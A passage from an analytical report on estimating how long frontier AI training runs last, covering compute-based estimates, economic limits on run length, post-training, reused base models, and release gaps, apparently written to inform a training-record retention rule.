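Anthropic had corrected a similar overestimate before. Willison (2025) quoted a writer's note that Anthropic had contacted them after publication to say that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model.

In the compute method, if the chip count and speed are right, the estimated duration is off by the same factor as *C*. Suppose a run uses 50,000 H100s, each achieving 400 trillion FLOP per second. An outsider who estimates the compute at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would get a duration of 174 days. If the true figure is 10²⁶ FLOP, the run took 58 days, and the estimate is almost four months too long.

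In practice, though, outsiders often guess the chip count and speed as well, and those guesses depend on the same assumptions. After Anthropic's statement, Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of this kind, revised his guess for some of the Claude Opus 4 models in a reply to backslashN. He had assumed about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic and the equivalent of 50,000 H100s. His new guess was roughly a quarter of the FLOP, in 16-bit arithmetic, and the equivalent of 25,000 H100s. An H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is half its 8-bit speed, so half as many chips would do a quarter of the work in the same time. His compute estimate could therefore be four times too high even if the implied duration was right. It would be a mistake to shorten every published duration estimate for closed models just because the compute was too high.

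Guessing compute from a model's abilities is riskier still. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a post by a company that builds coding models, reports that Magic matched the base version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro at predicting unseen text with about 50 times less compute. An analyst who knew Magic's chip count and speed but assumed that equal performance meant equal compute would overestimate its training time about 50-fold. The post also suggests that Kimi K3 was about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, so the assumption can fail even between successive models from one developer.

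For a retention rule, overestimating the duration is safer than underestimating it, but the compute method can also underestimate it because it leaves out downtime, as happened with OPT-175B. An estimate for a closed model can contain both errors, and there is no way to tell which is larger without a log or a chip-hour total from the developer.

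## Using economics to set an upper limit on run length

Outsiders can estimate how long a run is worth continuing even when its duration isn't published. Each year a dollar buys more computation, and training methods improve. If a developer spends years on one run, a rival that starts later with better chips and methods may finish on the same day with a better model. In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) expressed this trade-off as a formula and concluded that large runs are likely to last less than 14–15 months.

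### Starting now or waiting

Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and must finish training by a deadline, *T*. It spends the whole budget on chips on the day training starts, *S*, and uses those chips until the end. The computation that a dollar's worth of new chips can perform in a year grows exponentially:

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ exp(*gt*)

Here *H*₀ is today's value and *g* is the growth rate. By the deadline, each dollar has paid for this much computation:

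*F* = *H*(*S*) × (*T* − *S*)

A later start makes the first factor larger and the second smaller. Differentiating with respect to *S* gives the best starting date:

d*F*/d*S* = *H*(*S*) × [*g*(*T* − *S*) − 1]

This is zero when *T* − *S* = 1/*g*. Waiting another week gains more from better chips than it loses in running time if more time than that remains, and loses more than it gains if less remains.

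Sevilla and colleagues estimated that price-performance doubles every 2.46 years, so *g* is 0.281 per year and the best run lasts about 3.6 years. For example, if the deadline is five years away and chips bought today perform one unit of computation per year, starting at once yields 5 units. Waiting about 17 months, which leaves 3.6 years for the run, yields 5.3 units, and waiting four years yields 3.1.

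### What each scenario assumes

Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, and developers' budgets have been growing. Like improving chips, both trends give a developer more reason to wait. In the simplest cases, the best run length is 1 divided by the sum of the growth rates for chips, algorithms and budgets.

Sevilla and colleagues used a 44-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency over seven years, which is a continuous growth rate of 0.541 per year. For budgets, they used a continuous rate of 1.03 per year, which means budgets grow about 2.8-fold each year.

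| What grows | Chips added mid-run | Combined rate | Longest efficient run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | No | 0.281 | 3.6 years |
| Hardware, budget | Yes | 0.281 | 3.6 years |
| Hardware, algorithms | No | 0.822 | 1.2 years |
| Hardware, algorithms, budget | Yes | Solved numerically | 10.2 months |
| Hardware, budget | No | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, algorithms, budget | No | 1.85 | 6.5 months |

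A growing budget shortens the run only if the developer has to buy all its chips at the start. If it can add chips as money comes in, it doesn't need to delay the run to get a bigger budget, and the limit goes back to 3.6 years.

That changes once algorithms improve as well, because Sevilla and colleagues assume that the developer fixes its training method on the first day, so chips added in month eight still run the original method. When the budget is growing fast, much of the computation comes from these later chips, so an outdated method wastes more of it. They added this case in May 2026, and it gives an upper limit of 10.2 months.

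These figures differ between versions of *The longest training run*. A forum copy gives 2.52 months for the last scenario in the table, but Sevilla and colleagues corrected an error in that calculation in June 2023, which raised the result to 6.5 months. The introduction on their own page still says that runs without hardware upgrades will probably last less than 3 months.

Sevilla and colleagues expected most of their limits to be too high. Developers who can't predict progress will avoid tying up money in one long run, and breakdowns make long runs harder to complete. Renting also favours short runs, because a developer can wait until just before the deadline and then rent a very large number of chips. The biggest uncertainty was the rate of algorithmic progress, which came from image-recognition systems. They suspected that some kinds of progress had since been faster.

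### The 2025 update

In 2025 Epoch AI recalculated the hardware-and-algorithms scenario with newer estimates. It put hardware progress at 1.35 times a year and algorithmic progress at 3 times. The natural logarithm converts each yearly factor into a growth rate:

1 ÷ (ln 1.35 + ln 3) = 1 ÷ (0.300 + 1.099) = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months

Epoch's interval for the limit is 6.1 to 14.2 months, allowing for uncertainty in both rates. If training time keeps growing by a factor of 1.4 each year, frontier runs will reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

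The crossing date may be too early. The trend reaches 8.6 months in May 2027, which implies frontier runs of about 7.5 months in December 2026. Public figures for the largest runs are well below that. The run with the most compute in Epoch AI's table of training times is xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025, which took 90 days, while the trend implies about four months for that date.

The update left out growing budgets because Epoch thought developers could add new chips mid-run. But the scenario added in May 2026 shows that budgets still matter in that case if the training method stays fixed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that compute spending is growing 4x per year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. With those rates and the 2025 figures for hardware and algorithms, the 2026 equation gives limits of about 6.2 and 6.6 months. These limits are rough because the spending also covers serving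 customers and research, so the budget for a single run may grow at a different rate.

Epoch AI has also used a more cautious figure of one year. *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* treats this as a soft limit and estimates that the largest runs will reach it around March 2029. It notes that competition between products may keep runs shorter. Runs could exceed a year if developers expected slower progress in chips and algorithms, or slower growth in investment.

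### How the limit depends on algorithmic progress

With hardware progress at 1.35 times a year, algorithmic progress has the larger effect on the limit, and estimates of it vary widely. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put it at about 6 times a year, twice the factor in Epoch's update. At that rate the limit is:

1 ÷ (ln 1.35 + ln 6) = 1 ÷ (0.300 + 1.792) = 0.478 years, or about 5.7 months

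Ho and colleagues combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability. They used three Llama model families to estimate how much ability extra compute adds when the training recipe stays the same, and attributed the rest of the improvement in leading models to algorithms.

The estimate depends heavily on which model family is used. The first two Llama generations imply algorithmic progress of 5x and 4x a year, while Llama 3.1 implies 20x. Across all three, the range is 1x to 50x. The limit on run length is 40 months at 1x, which means algorithms don't improve at all, and less than 3 months at 50x.

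Other estimates of algorithmic progress differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds a gain of about 1.6 times a year when data and model size are held fixed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 forum post whose author disclaims expertise, puts improvements to the core learning algorithm at only about 30% a year. The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which estimates that the compute needed to match an existing level of ability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year when gains from post-training are included.

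| Algorithmic progress per year | What the estimate covers | Limit, months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | Core learning algorithm | 21 |
| 1.6 times | Algorithms at fixed data and size | 16 |
| 3 times | Epoch's 2025 figure | 8.6 |
| 6 times | Benchmark scores of leading models | 5.7 |
| 16–60 times | Catching up with an existing level of ability | 2.7–3.9 |

All of these estimates are too broad for the formula, which should include only the improvement a developer must start later to get. Better post-training doesn't count, because a developer can apply it to a base model that began pretraining long ago. The estimates of 6 times and above therefore probably make the limit too short.

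Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most progress in training efficiency may come from better data. A developer can switch to better data partway through a run, but cannot improve the part already completed. Estimates that exclude data improvements probably set the upper limit on run length too high.

Progress may also be speeding up. AP (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. The finding came from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an outside evaluator that had unusual access to the company. If the growth rate of algorithmic progress had doubled too, Epoch's figure of 3 times a year would become 9 times, and the limit would fall to 4.8 months. But faster development doesn't necessarily mean faster algorithmic progress, and outsiders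 can't check the connection because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Testing the argument against real runs

The formula can predict plausible run lengths even if developers don't reason this way when planning runs. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tests both the limits and the reasoning behind them. It came out of a spring 2023 mentoring programme between Epoch and a Harvard student group.

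The post starts from 746 training runs in Epoch's datasets, of which 95 had a recorded length and the other necessary information. The longest lasted 4,320 hours, or about six months. The post compares this with four versions of the limit, which are 42.6, 9.96, 9.12 and 5.4 months. Two of them use a newer estimate of algorithmic progress. The longest run exceeded only the 5.4-month limit.

The longest run was almost certainly that of OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the video game Dota 2. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports 180 days of training, but restarts and reversions to earlier versions spread those days over 296 calendar days (9.7 months), from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019. A retention rule has to count calendar time, so this run also exceeds the 9.12-month limit.

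The post's evidence against this reasoning is developers' choice of chips. The average run used a chip model released 2.54 years earlier, which roughly halved the computation per dollar. If developers had timed their runs to get the best hardware, they should have used more recent chips. Developers who trained for longer also didn't generally use less cost-effective chips than others in the same year, although the trade-off implies that they would.

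New generations of chips also come out only every year or two, so delaying a run of a few months usually doesn't give the developer access to a better one. And chips keep much of their value after a run ends, because their owner can use them for something else or rent them out. Buying them shortly before a deadline therefore costs less than the formula implies.

The post also finds that longer runs delivered much more computation per dollar, which suggests that many developers could have gained by training longer. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the post calculates computation per dollar by multiplying chip performance by run length. Run lengths in the sample vary by several orders of magnitude, so a strong correlation between run length and computation per dollar was almost inevitable.

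The sample is also a poor guide to frontier training. The post checks whether larger runs fit the theory better, but it counts any run above 10²⁰ FLOP as large. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 380,000 times that much compute.

Many of the researchers contacted for the post about how they chose run lengths didn't reply or couldn't share the information. People in the online community of EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, answered that progress was too unpredictable to plan around. They also claimed that OpenAI had lengthened GPT-4's training by changing hardware partway through.

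The author was more than 95% confident that the theory did not describe how developers had chosen run lengths in the past, and 85% confident that it would not in future. The author still considered the limits plausible, and roughly estimated that runs before 2030 would last no more than about six months.

Jaime Sevilla, the original analysis's lead author, conceded part of this in a reply to *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*. As he understood it, developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing later. He still thought the argument gave a compelling upper limit, and expected a limit of about a year to be roughly binding while chips and algorithms kept improving at recent rates. He noted that recent large runs took up to 90 days and that runs were getting about 30% longer each year, so simple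 extrapolation gave nine-month runs by the end of the decade.

His position is consistent with the original argument, which relied more on competition than on careful planning. Sevilla and colleagues wrote that developers who trained for much longer or shorter than the best length would fall behind, whatever their reasons. An average over 95 mostly small runs can't show whether this is true of the few developers at the frontier.

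### An efficient run and a possible run

The formula gives the most efficient run length, but a longer run may be only slightly less efficient. A run of length *L* achieves a share *gL* × exp(1 − *gL*) of the best possible result. The table applies this to Epoch's 8.6-month limit, counting better algorithms as extra compute.

| Run length, months | Compared with the best length | Share of the best result |
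|---|---|---|
| 4 | Half | 82% |
| 9 | Equal | 100% |
| 13 | 1.5 times | 91% |
| 17 | Twice | 74% |
| 26 | Three times | 41% |

A developer that trained for 13 months would lose only 9%. It might still be competitive, especially if it had other advantages such as more chips or better data. At 26 months, the loss is large enough that a company trying to have the best model would probably avoid a run that long.

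OpenAI Five shows how a developer can keep training a model well past the efficient run length. About every two weeks, Berner and colleagues changed the training setup or adapted it to a new version of the game. They kept the existing weights each time because starting again would have taken too much time and money. A commenter on the forum copy of *The longest training run* pointed out that when OpenAI later trained a new version from scratch with the final setup, it needed only 20% as much training. Continuing the long run did, however, let OpenAI adopt a new version of the game eight days before its system beat the world champions.

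The limit also assumes that a developer can get better or more chips by waiting. A university team with time on a public supercomputer often can't, because the machine may stay the same for years. If the machine has 4,096 H100s, each achieving 400 trillion FLOP per second, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes 71 days and one of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 706 days. The formula doesn't rule out the larger run, though the team might decide it isn't worth doing.

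Like BLOOM, some other models had long training runs with modest compute. Epoch AI lists 180 days for Falcon-180B, a 2023 model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and 133 days for EXAONE 4.0, a 2025 model from LG. Falcon-180B used about a tenth of Llama 3.1 405B's compute, and EXAONE 4.0 used about a fourteenth.

The limit also depends on the deadline. A government laboratory with no competitor, or a company far ahead of its rivals, can let a run continue as long as the model keeps improving. Agreements to slow development could give more developers that freedom. Kaplan describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist that developers adopt common limits on their models' measured performance and not exceed each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A developer that had to wait at such a limit would lose less by training slowly. More generally,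 the formula does not constrain a developer with its own reasons to spread a run over a longer time.

For a retention rule, the limit supports only the assumption that a well-funded developer competing to release the best model is unlikely to spend much more than a year on one pretraining run. The upper end of Epoch's interval, 14.2 months, is safer for planning than the 8.6-month estimate, because half of the plausible values lie above 8.6. Neither figure includes post-training or the earlier training of a reused base model. A rule that also applies to developers with few chips or no pressure to finish can't rely on the limit.

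The limit also needs recalculating as the rate of progress changes. Faster progress makes long runs less attractive, so an existing retention period would still be long enough. But if algorithmic progress slowed from 3x a year to 1.5x, the limit would rise from 8.6 months to 17, and a retention period based on the old figure could be too short for runs already under way.

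## Adding post-training and reused base models

Even an accurate figure for pretraining time can greatly understate the training span. DeepSeek pretrained V3 in about 54 days, but it was still releasing models with weights from that run more than a year after the run began. Most of the difference comes from the age of the base model, and the rest from post-training, which takes hours to weeks in published figures but could take longer.

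### What happens in post-training

Post-training often begins with supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Because the text already exists, the chips can process all the tokens of an example at once, as in pretraining.

Reinforcement learning is slower because the model has to write its own training material. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) and Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a coding model from an American software company, describe similar loops:

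1. The software picks a task, such as fixing a bug, and the model makes several separate attempts at it.
2. A test or another model scores each attempt.
3. The software subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score.
4. It adjusts the weights to make above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely.
5. The chips that generate attempts receive the new weights, and the loop starts again.

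If four attempts score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, so the first two count as +0.5 and the others as −0.5. If all four succeed, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. A developer therefore needs harder tasks as the model improves. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes selecting and creating harder tasks throughout the run.

Because the model produces each token from the ones before it, extra chips let it make more attempts at once but do little to speed up a single one. Cursor reports that attempts can span hundreds of thousands of tokens. At an assumed 50 tokens per second, an attempt of 200,000 tokens takes 67 minutes, plus any time spent running code. If the developer waited for one such attempt before each of 1,000 updates, this stage would last 46 days.

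Developers can avoid much of that wait by generating attempts and training at the same time. For Composer 2, Cursor used separate groups of chips for the two jobs, and the generating chips could switch to newer weights partway through an attempt. This overlap is limited because an attempt that began under much older weights is of little use for improving the current model. DeepSeek leaves some of these attempts out of the update if they scored below average.

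Some stages also can't start until others finish. For V3.2, DeepSeek trained specialist models in six domains, including mathematics and programming, and used their output to train the final model. That model then went through thousands more steps of reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a different last stage, in which one model learns to match the specialists' predictions on text it generates itself. A developer can train all the specialists at once, but it can't combine their skills until they are ready.

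### Published durations and compute shares

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists only 5,000 chip-hours of post-training, which is less than two and a half hours on the full cluster of 2,048 chips. But this count covers only V3's own official training. It excludes earlier research and experiments, as well as the training of the R1-series model from which V3 learned some of its reasoning.

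R1 took longer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that training took about 198 hours on 512 H800s for R1-Zero, an experimental model trained by reinforcement learning alone, and about 80 hours on the same number of chips for R1. Preparing the fine-tuning data took another 5,000 chip-hours. The total is about 147,000 chip-hours, nearly 30 times V3's figure, but the two training periods add up to less than 12 days.

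For V3.2, DeepSeek reports a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pretraining cost. If that cost refers to V3's original pretraining, the budget was at least 266,000 chip-hours, which would take 5 days on 2,048 chips or 22 days on 512.

The Allen Institute's *Olmo 3* (2025) reports calendar time directly. Post-training the 32-billion-weight model took about nine days, including repeated runs to find good settings. For supervised fine-tuning, the institute tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. This used about 37,000 chip-hours but took only a day and a half. An analyst who assumed that one group of 256 chips did all the work would estimate six days from the chip-hours.

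Later training can also use more compute than the base did, as it did for Cursor's Composer 2. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot. It first did continued pretraining (further training on a large body of text, mostly code), then reinforcement learning. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor vice president said that only about a quarter of the final model's compute came from the base, so Cursor's own training used about three times as much.

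Release dates limit how long that training can have taken. The newsletter Natural 20 dates K2.5's release to January 2026, and Composer 2 was out by 23 March. Cursor therefore finished the training in less than 12 weeks, unless it had early access to the weights.

| Model | Later training, as reported or inferred | Compared with the base's training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5,000 chip-hours, about 2.4 hours on 2,048 chips | 0.2% of chip-hours |
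| DeepSeek-R1, with R1-Zero | About 278 hours on 512 chips, plus data preparation | 5.5% of chip-hours |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Duration unknown | More than 10% of cost |
| Olmo 3 32B | About 9 days | Unknown |
| Composer 2 | Less than 12 weeks, including continued pretraining | About 300% of compute |

The percentages use different measures, so they show only roughly how far later training can grow, and they don't convert directly into days. None of these figures shows a language model in post-training for many months, and comparable figures for the leading closed models aren't public. OpenAI Five's 296 calendar days of reinforcement learning show that a long run is possible, although that system played a video game and wasn't a language model.

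### The DeepSeek-V3 family

DeepSeek's documents show that V3, R1, V3.1 and V3.2 all come from the same pretraining run, so training for all four began on the same day.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) divides R1's training into five stages. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero, then used some of its output to fine-tune another model, and then applied reinforcement learning to that model. In the fourth stage, DeepSeek went back to the original V3 base and fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples. A final round of reinforcement learning produced R1. The definition of a training history used for retention excludes the first three stages, because R1 did not inherit their weights. A log that goes back to V3's first step would still cover them, since R1-Zero also started from the V3 base.

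DeepSeek extended its V3 base model twice in 2025. According to the V3.1 model page, DeepSeek made the V3.1 base by training the original V3 checkpoint on another 839 billion tokens of long text. For V3.2, it started from the base of V3.1-Terminus, the last version of V3.1, and trained it on about 946 billion more tokens.

These additions probably took days or weeks. At V3's average pretraining speed, 2,048 chips would process the 839 billion tokens in 3 days and the 946 billion in 3.5. But V3's long-text stage took about five times as long per token, and at that speed the two additions would take 16 and 18 days. DeepSeek hasn't published the number of chips it used for either.

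The start date of V3's training isn't public either, but training must have begun by about 30 October 2024. All of V3's official training would take 57 days on the full cluster, and DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) dates the release to 26 December 2024. Any pause or testing period would mean that training began earlier.

| Model | Starting weights | Release | From first step to release, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
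| V3 | Random | 26 December 2024 | 57 days (1.9 months) |
| R1 | V3 base | 20 January 2025 | 82 days (2.7 months) |
| V3.1 | V3 base | 21 August 2025 | 295 days (9.7 months) |
| V3.2 | V3.1-Terminus base | 1 December 2025 | 397 days (13 months) |

A model's training span is the figure in the last column minus its release gap. DeepSeek doesn't publish the date of the last update, so the exact spans are unknown. If V3.2's last update came 20 days before release, its training span was at least 377 days. Even with V3's latest possible start, V3.2's span was more than a year if its release gap was shorter than 32 days.

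The change log also lists updates to V3 in March 2025 and to R1 in May, but not their base models. If DeepSeek built both on the V3 base, it released the March update at least 145 days after the first training step and the May update at least 210 days after it.

DeepSeek pretrained V4 as a new base on more than 32 trillion tokens, but within months it was again reusing an existing model. It released a preview of V4-Flash on 24 April 2026 and an updated version on 31 July. According to DeepSeek, the July version kept the same architecture and size and "was only re-post-trained". The July version's development history up to release is therefore 98 days longer than the preview's, although the additional post-training may have taken far less time than that.

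Outsiders can't reliably tell from a model's architecture whether its base is new. DeepSeek-V3.2 uses a different attention mechanism from V3.1, which changes how the model draws on earlier tokens, but DeepSeek added it by continuing to train the old weights. V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, also has a new architecture, and DeepSeek didn't state in the change log whether it trained the model from scratch.

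### OpenAI's models between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5

Much less is known about reuse at OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* names no source for its main claim about the base model. It lists GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3-Codex and 5.4 as the releases leading up to GPT-5.5 but doesn't identify their base models.

OpenAI's EU summary supports part of that claim by stating that GPT-5.5 doesn't modify a prior model. That statement doesn't settle whether the earlier GPT-5 models shared an older base.

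If the press claim is right, OpenAI may have built them on the GPT-4.5 base, or on an older one such as GPT-4o's. It could also have continued pretraining an old base, as DeepSeek did, and that might not count as "fully retrained". The models in the series could also have had different bases.

The length of GPT-5.4's history would depend heavily on which base it used. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and GPT-5.4 was out by March 2026, when Cursor compared it with Composer 2. By then, its history was more than a year long if it came from GPT-4.5's base, or about 22 months plus the time GPT-4o took to train if it came from GPT-4o's. But if the press claim is wrong and OpenAI pretrained a new base for GPT-5.4, the history could be only a few months.

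An inspector therefore can't tell from a model's name or release date when its training history began. The developer would have to disclose which weights it started from, and the EU's documentation form doesn't require this for unreleased weights.

### Building on another company's base

When a developer starts from another company's model, it doesn't control the earliest training records. Cursor could show an inspector how it trained Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, but Moonshot or its cloud provider would hold any chip logs from K2.5's pretraining. An American inspector would probably need help from Moonshot or the Chinese government to get them.

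Cursor's own stages also involved several sites. The training job used GPUs in three regions, and another company, Fireworks AI, helped generate attempts on clusters in the United States and Europe. After each update, Cursor uploaded the changes in the weights to shared cloud storage, and each cluster downloaded them and rebuilt the full model. A complete set of usage records would therefore have to cover the clusters that generated attempts. If those clusters' logs were deleted before the training site's, an inspector might find records of the weight updates but not of the work that generated the attempts behind them.

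The inspector also has to know that there is another company to ask. VentureBeat reports that Cursor's launch announcement didn't mention Kimi, and that an outside developer found the model's identifier within hours by intercepting Cursor's network traffic. Cursor then confirmed the finding. A more careful company could have hidden the identifier, so a rule can't depend on outsiders finding it.

The chain can be longer than two models. Cursor announced in May 2026 that Composer 2.5 used the same K2.5 checkpoint. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* describes a Cursor chart that attributes 85% of the model's compute to Cursor, 7.5% to K2.5 and 7.5% to the earlier Kimi K2. This suggests that K2.5 continued from K2. Composer 2.5's history would then include two Moonshot models, and if Cursor's own records began after K2.5's January release, they would omit at least four months of that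 history.

Cursor's training for Composer 2 used three times the original model's compute, which is nine times the European Commission's one-third threshold for modified models. But the duties that come with crossing that threshold cover only Cursor's changes, so they wouldn't require Cursor to provide the missing Moonshot records.

Using another company's base model may be a temporary step for a growing developer. Cursor also announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI. The two companies' own records would include the start of that model's training.

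### How long to keep a base model's records

A rule covering reused base models can either require developers to keep a base model's records for as long as anyone builds on it or set a fixed retention period, which would leave gaps in the histories of later models.

DeepSeek-V3.2 shows how long the gap can be. If a 12-month retention rule had applied and an inspector had secured the log on the day V3.2 was released, the log would have gone back only to 1 December 2024. If V3's training started on 30 October, the first 32 of its 54 days of pretraining would already have been deleted. An inspector who came a month later would have found nothing from V3's original training.

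The main argument for keeping base-model records longer is that pretraining the base can account for most of the compute. It made up about 96% of V3's reported chip-hours. Without the base records, an inspector measuring V3.2's total compute would have to trust DeepSeek's published figures for much of it, and couldn't use Shavit's random-seed test to confirm that the training history began with an untrained model.

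A fixed period would also give developers a reason to wait. A developer could train a large base in breach of a compute limit, leave it unused until the records expired, and then present a new model as a small extension of old weights. The base would become less competitive in the meantime as rivals improved, but DeepSeek reports that V3.2 performed comparably to GPT-5, so a base can still be useful after a year.

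To close this loophole, a rule could allow a developer to build on a base model only while it still holds that model's records. The developer could delete the records after the normal period, but would then have to stop developing models from that base. The developer knows its own plans and would make this decision itself, so the rule would not depend on a prediction of how long a base model will stay in use.

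For a base model with public weights, however, keeping the records until everyone stops using it could mean keeping them for ever. DeepSeek publishes V3.1 under the permissive MIT licence, and the model's page shows about 229,000 downloads in one month. The company can't know which of those users are training new models, or when the last one will stop. It would have to store terabytes of intermediate weights, along with sensitive details of its methods, to support inspections of models it doesn't own.

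A fixed period is easier to enforce because the deletion date depends only on a record's age, not on which models share a base. The loss is also smaller when most of the training is new. If Cursor's figures are right, complete records of its own work would cover about three-quarters of Composer 2's compute and 85% of Composer 2.5's, though the base would still be unverified.

The case for keeping the records is stronger when a developer reuses its own base model. The developer knows when it reuses the weights, and it can pass on the storage cost or start a new base. For a public base from another company, the same condition could bar small developers from using a model because its maker won't share records. The condition could still be justified for large modifications, because a company that can afford several times the base's compute can probably negotiate access to the records.

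Inspecting the base model before its training records expire would reduce the need to keep them all. The inspector could check the training transcript and save a fingerprint of the finished base weights. When a later model appeared, another inspector would only have to confirm that its training started from weights with the same fingerprint, then check the records made since. But the fingerprint can't show how the base was trained unless someone checked the transcript before it expired. For Composer 2.5, someone would have had to inspect K2.5 at Moonshot, and probably K2 before it.

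## Measuring the gap between training and release

Published figures for the wait between training and release range from about a week to ten months. They are hard to compare because people start counting from different events, and hardly anyone starts from the last weight update, when the release gap begins.

### Which events have public dates

The public learns when pretraining ended, if at all, through a leaked memo or an employee's later recollection. The date of the last update to the model is even harder to find. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company took "snapshots" of the model at various points in training and ran its published tests on the final one unless otherwise stated. Outsiders cannot calculate the release gap without the date of that final snapshot.

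Later events leave more evidence. Developers sometimes announce when their staff began using a model, and outside evaluators often report when they got access. Releases have exact dates, but a model can have two. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra for a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026, and promised in *GPT-6 Astra* that paying customers would follow "over the coming days". The first group were members of OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). EU law requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives 3 September as the day the model entered the EU market, so OpenAI evidently treated the limited release as the legally relevant one.

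These events can also overlap, because a developer can give staff or outside testers an early version while it trains a later one. An interval that starts with first use or testing may therefore be longer than the release gap. An interval that starts at the end of pretraining is also longer, because it includes post-training.

### Older models that waited for months

GPT-4 has the clearest record of a long wait. In August 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reposted a message dating the end of GPT-4's training to 8 August 2022, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (*OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布*). OpenAI released the model 218 days later, on 14 March 2023. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck and Anders put the interval at about seven months, measured from the end of pretraining. OpenAI did its post-training during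 those months, so the gap between the end of post-training and release was shorter, though by how much isn't public.

Buck and Anders also write that OpenAI kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for ten months. Their footnote counts from November 2023, when "Q*" already existed, to the release in September 2024. Press reports used the name Q* for an internal research project at OpenAI. OpenAI could have had a working method in November and trained the released weights much later. The ten months therefore measure how long OpenAI kept a discovery secret, and the gap between training and release could have been a small part of that.

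Anthropic held back its first Claude model for "roughly six months" because it was unsure of the model's safety and didn't want to start a race, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalled at a Council on Foreign Relations event (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He places the decision just before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The six months presumably began when Anthropic could have launched the model, and the company may have kept training it during the delay.

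Amodei was vaguer in January 2025, when he wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been trained 9–12 months earlier, which points to some time between January and April 2024. Anthropic released one version of the model in June 2024 and an improved version under the same name in October. The wait was two to five months if he meant the June version, and six to nine if he meant the October version. He also didn't specify whether "training" included post-training. The remark is too ambiguous to be much use for setting a retention period, but it suggests that waits of several months had not ended with GPT-4.

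### GPT-5.5 and the report of 24 March

Most accounts of GPT-5.5 imply a much shorter wait. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* relays a 24 March 2026 story from the news site The Information about a memo to OpenAI's staff. In the memo, chief executive Sam Altman said the company had finished pretraining a model codenamed Spud and expected to have a very strong model in "a few weeks". OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 30 days after the story, and Axios's *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* confirms that this model was Spud.

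24 March is the date of a news story, but *OpenAI Raises $122 Billion, Kills Sora and Reveals a Model Called Spud* (Law, 2026), published a week later, gave it as the day pretraining finished. Pretraining could have ended well before Altman wrote his memo.

Vladimir Nesov, who also estimated the compute of Claude models, had a reason to think that it did. When GPT-5.5 came out, he considered it unlikely that a model that had just finished pretraining on 24 March could be released a month later. He argued that either Spud was a different, larger model or the report was misleading, because pretraining had ended earlier or the stage that had just ended wasn't pretraining. Brockman then confirmed that GPT-5.5 was Spud, which rules out the first explanation.

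The testing dates support Nesov's doubt. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, began testing a version of GPT-5.5 on 2 April. If pretraining had ended on 24 March, OpenAI would have had nine days to turn a base model into one ready for outside evaluation. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) also mentions feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before release, and some Nvidia employees had tested the model for several weeks.

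In mid-March, Altman also told a conference that OpenAI was training what he hoped would be the best model in the world at its site in Abilene, Texas. Nesov thought this plausibly referred to GPT-5.5's reinforcement learning, which would mean pretraining had ended by about six weeks before release. Thompson (2026), in *GPT 6*, an independent tracker's page on OpenAI's models, instead took Altman to mean GPT-6. The remark doesn't establish when pretraining ended, and 30 days is best treated as a minimum for the time from pretraining to release.

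The release gap itself could still have been shorter than that. SecureBio tested two versions between 2 and 9 April, which suggests OpenAI was still changing the weights around then. If so, the last update came less than three weeks before release.

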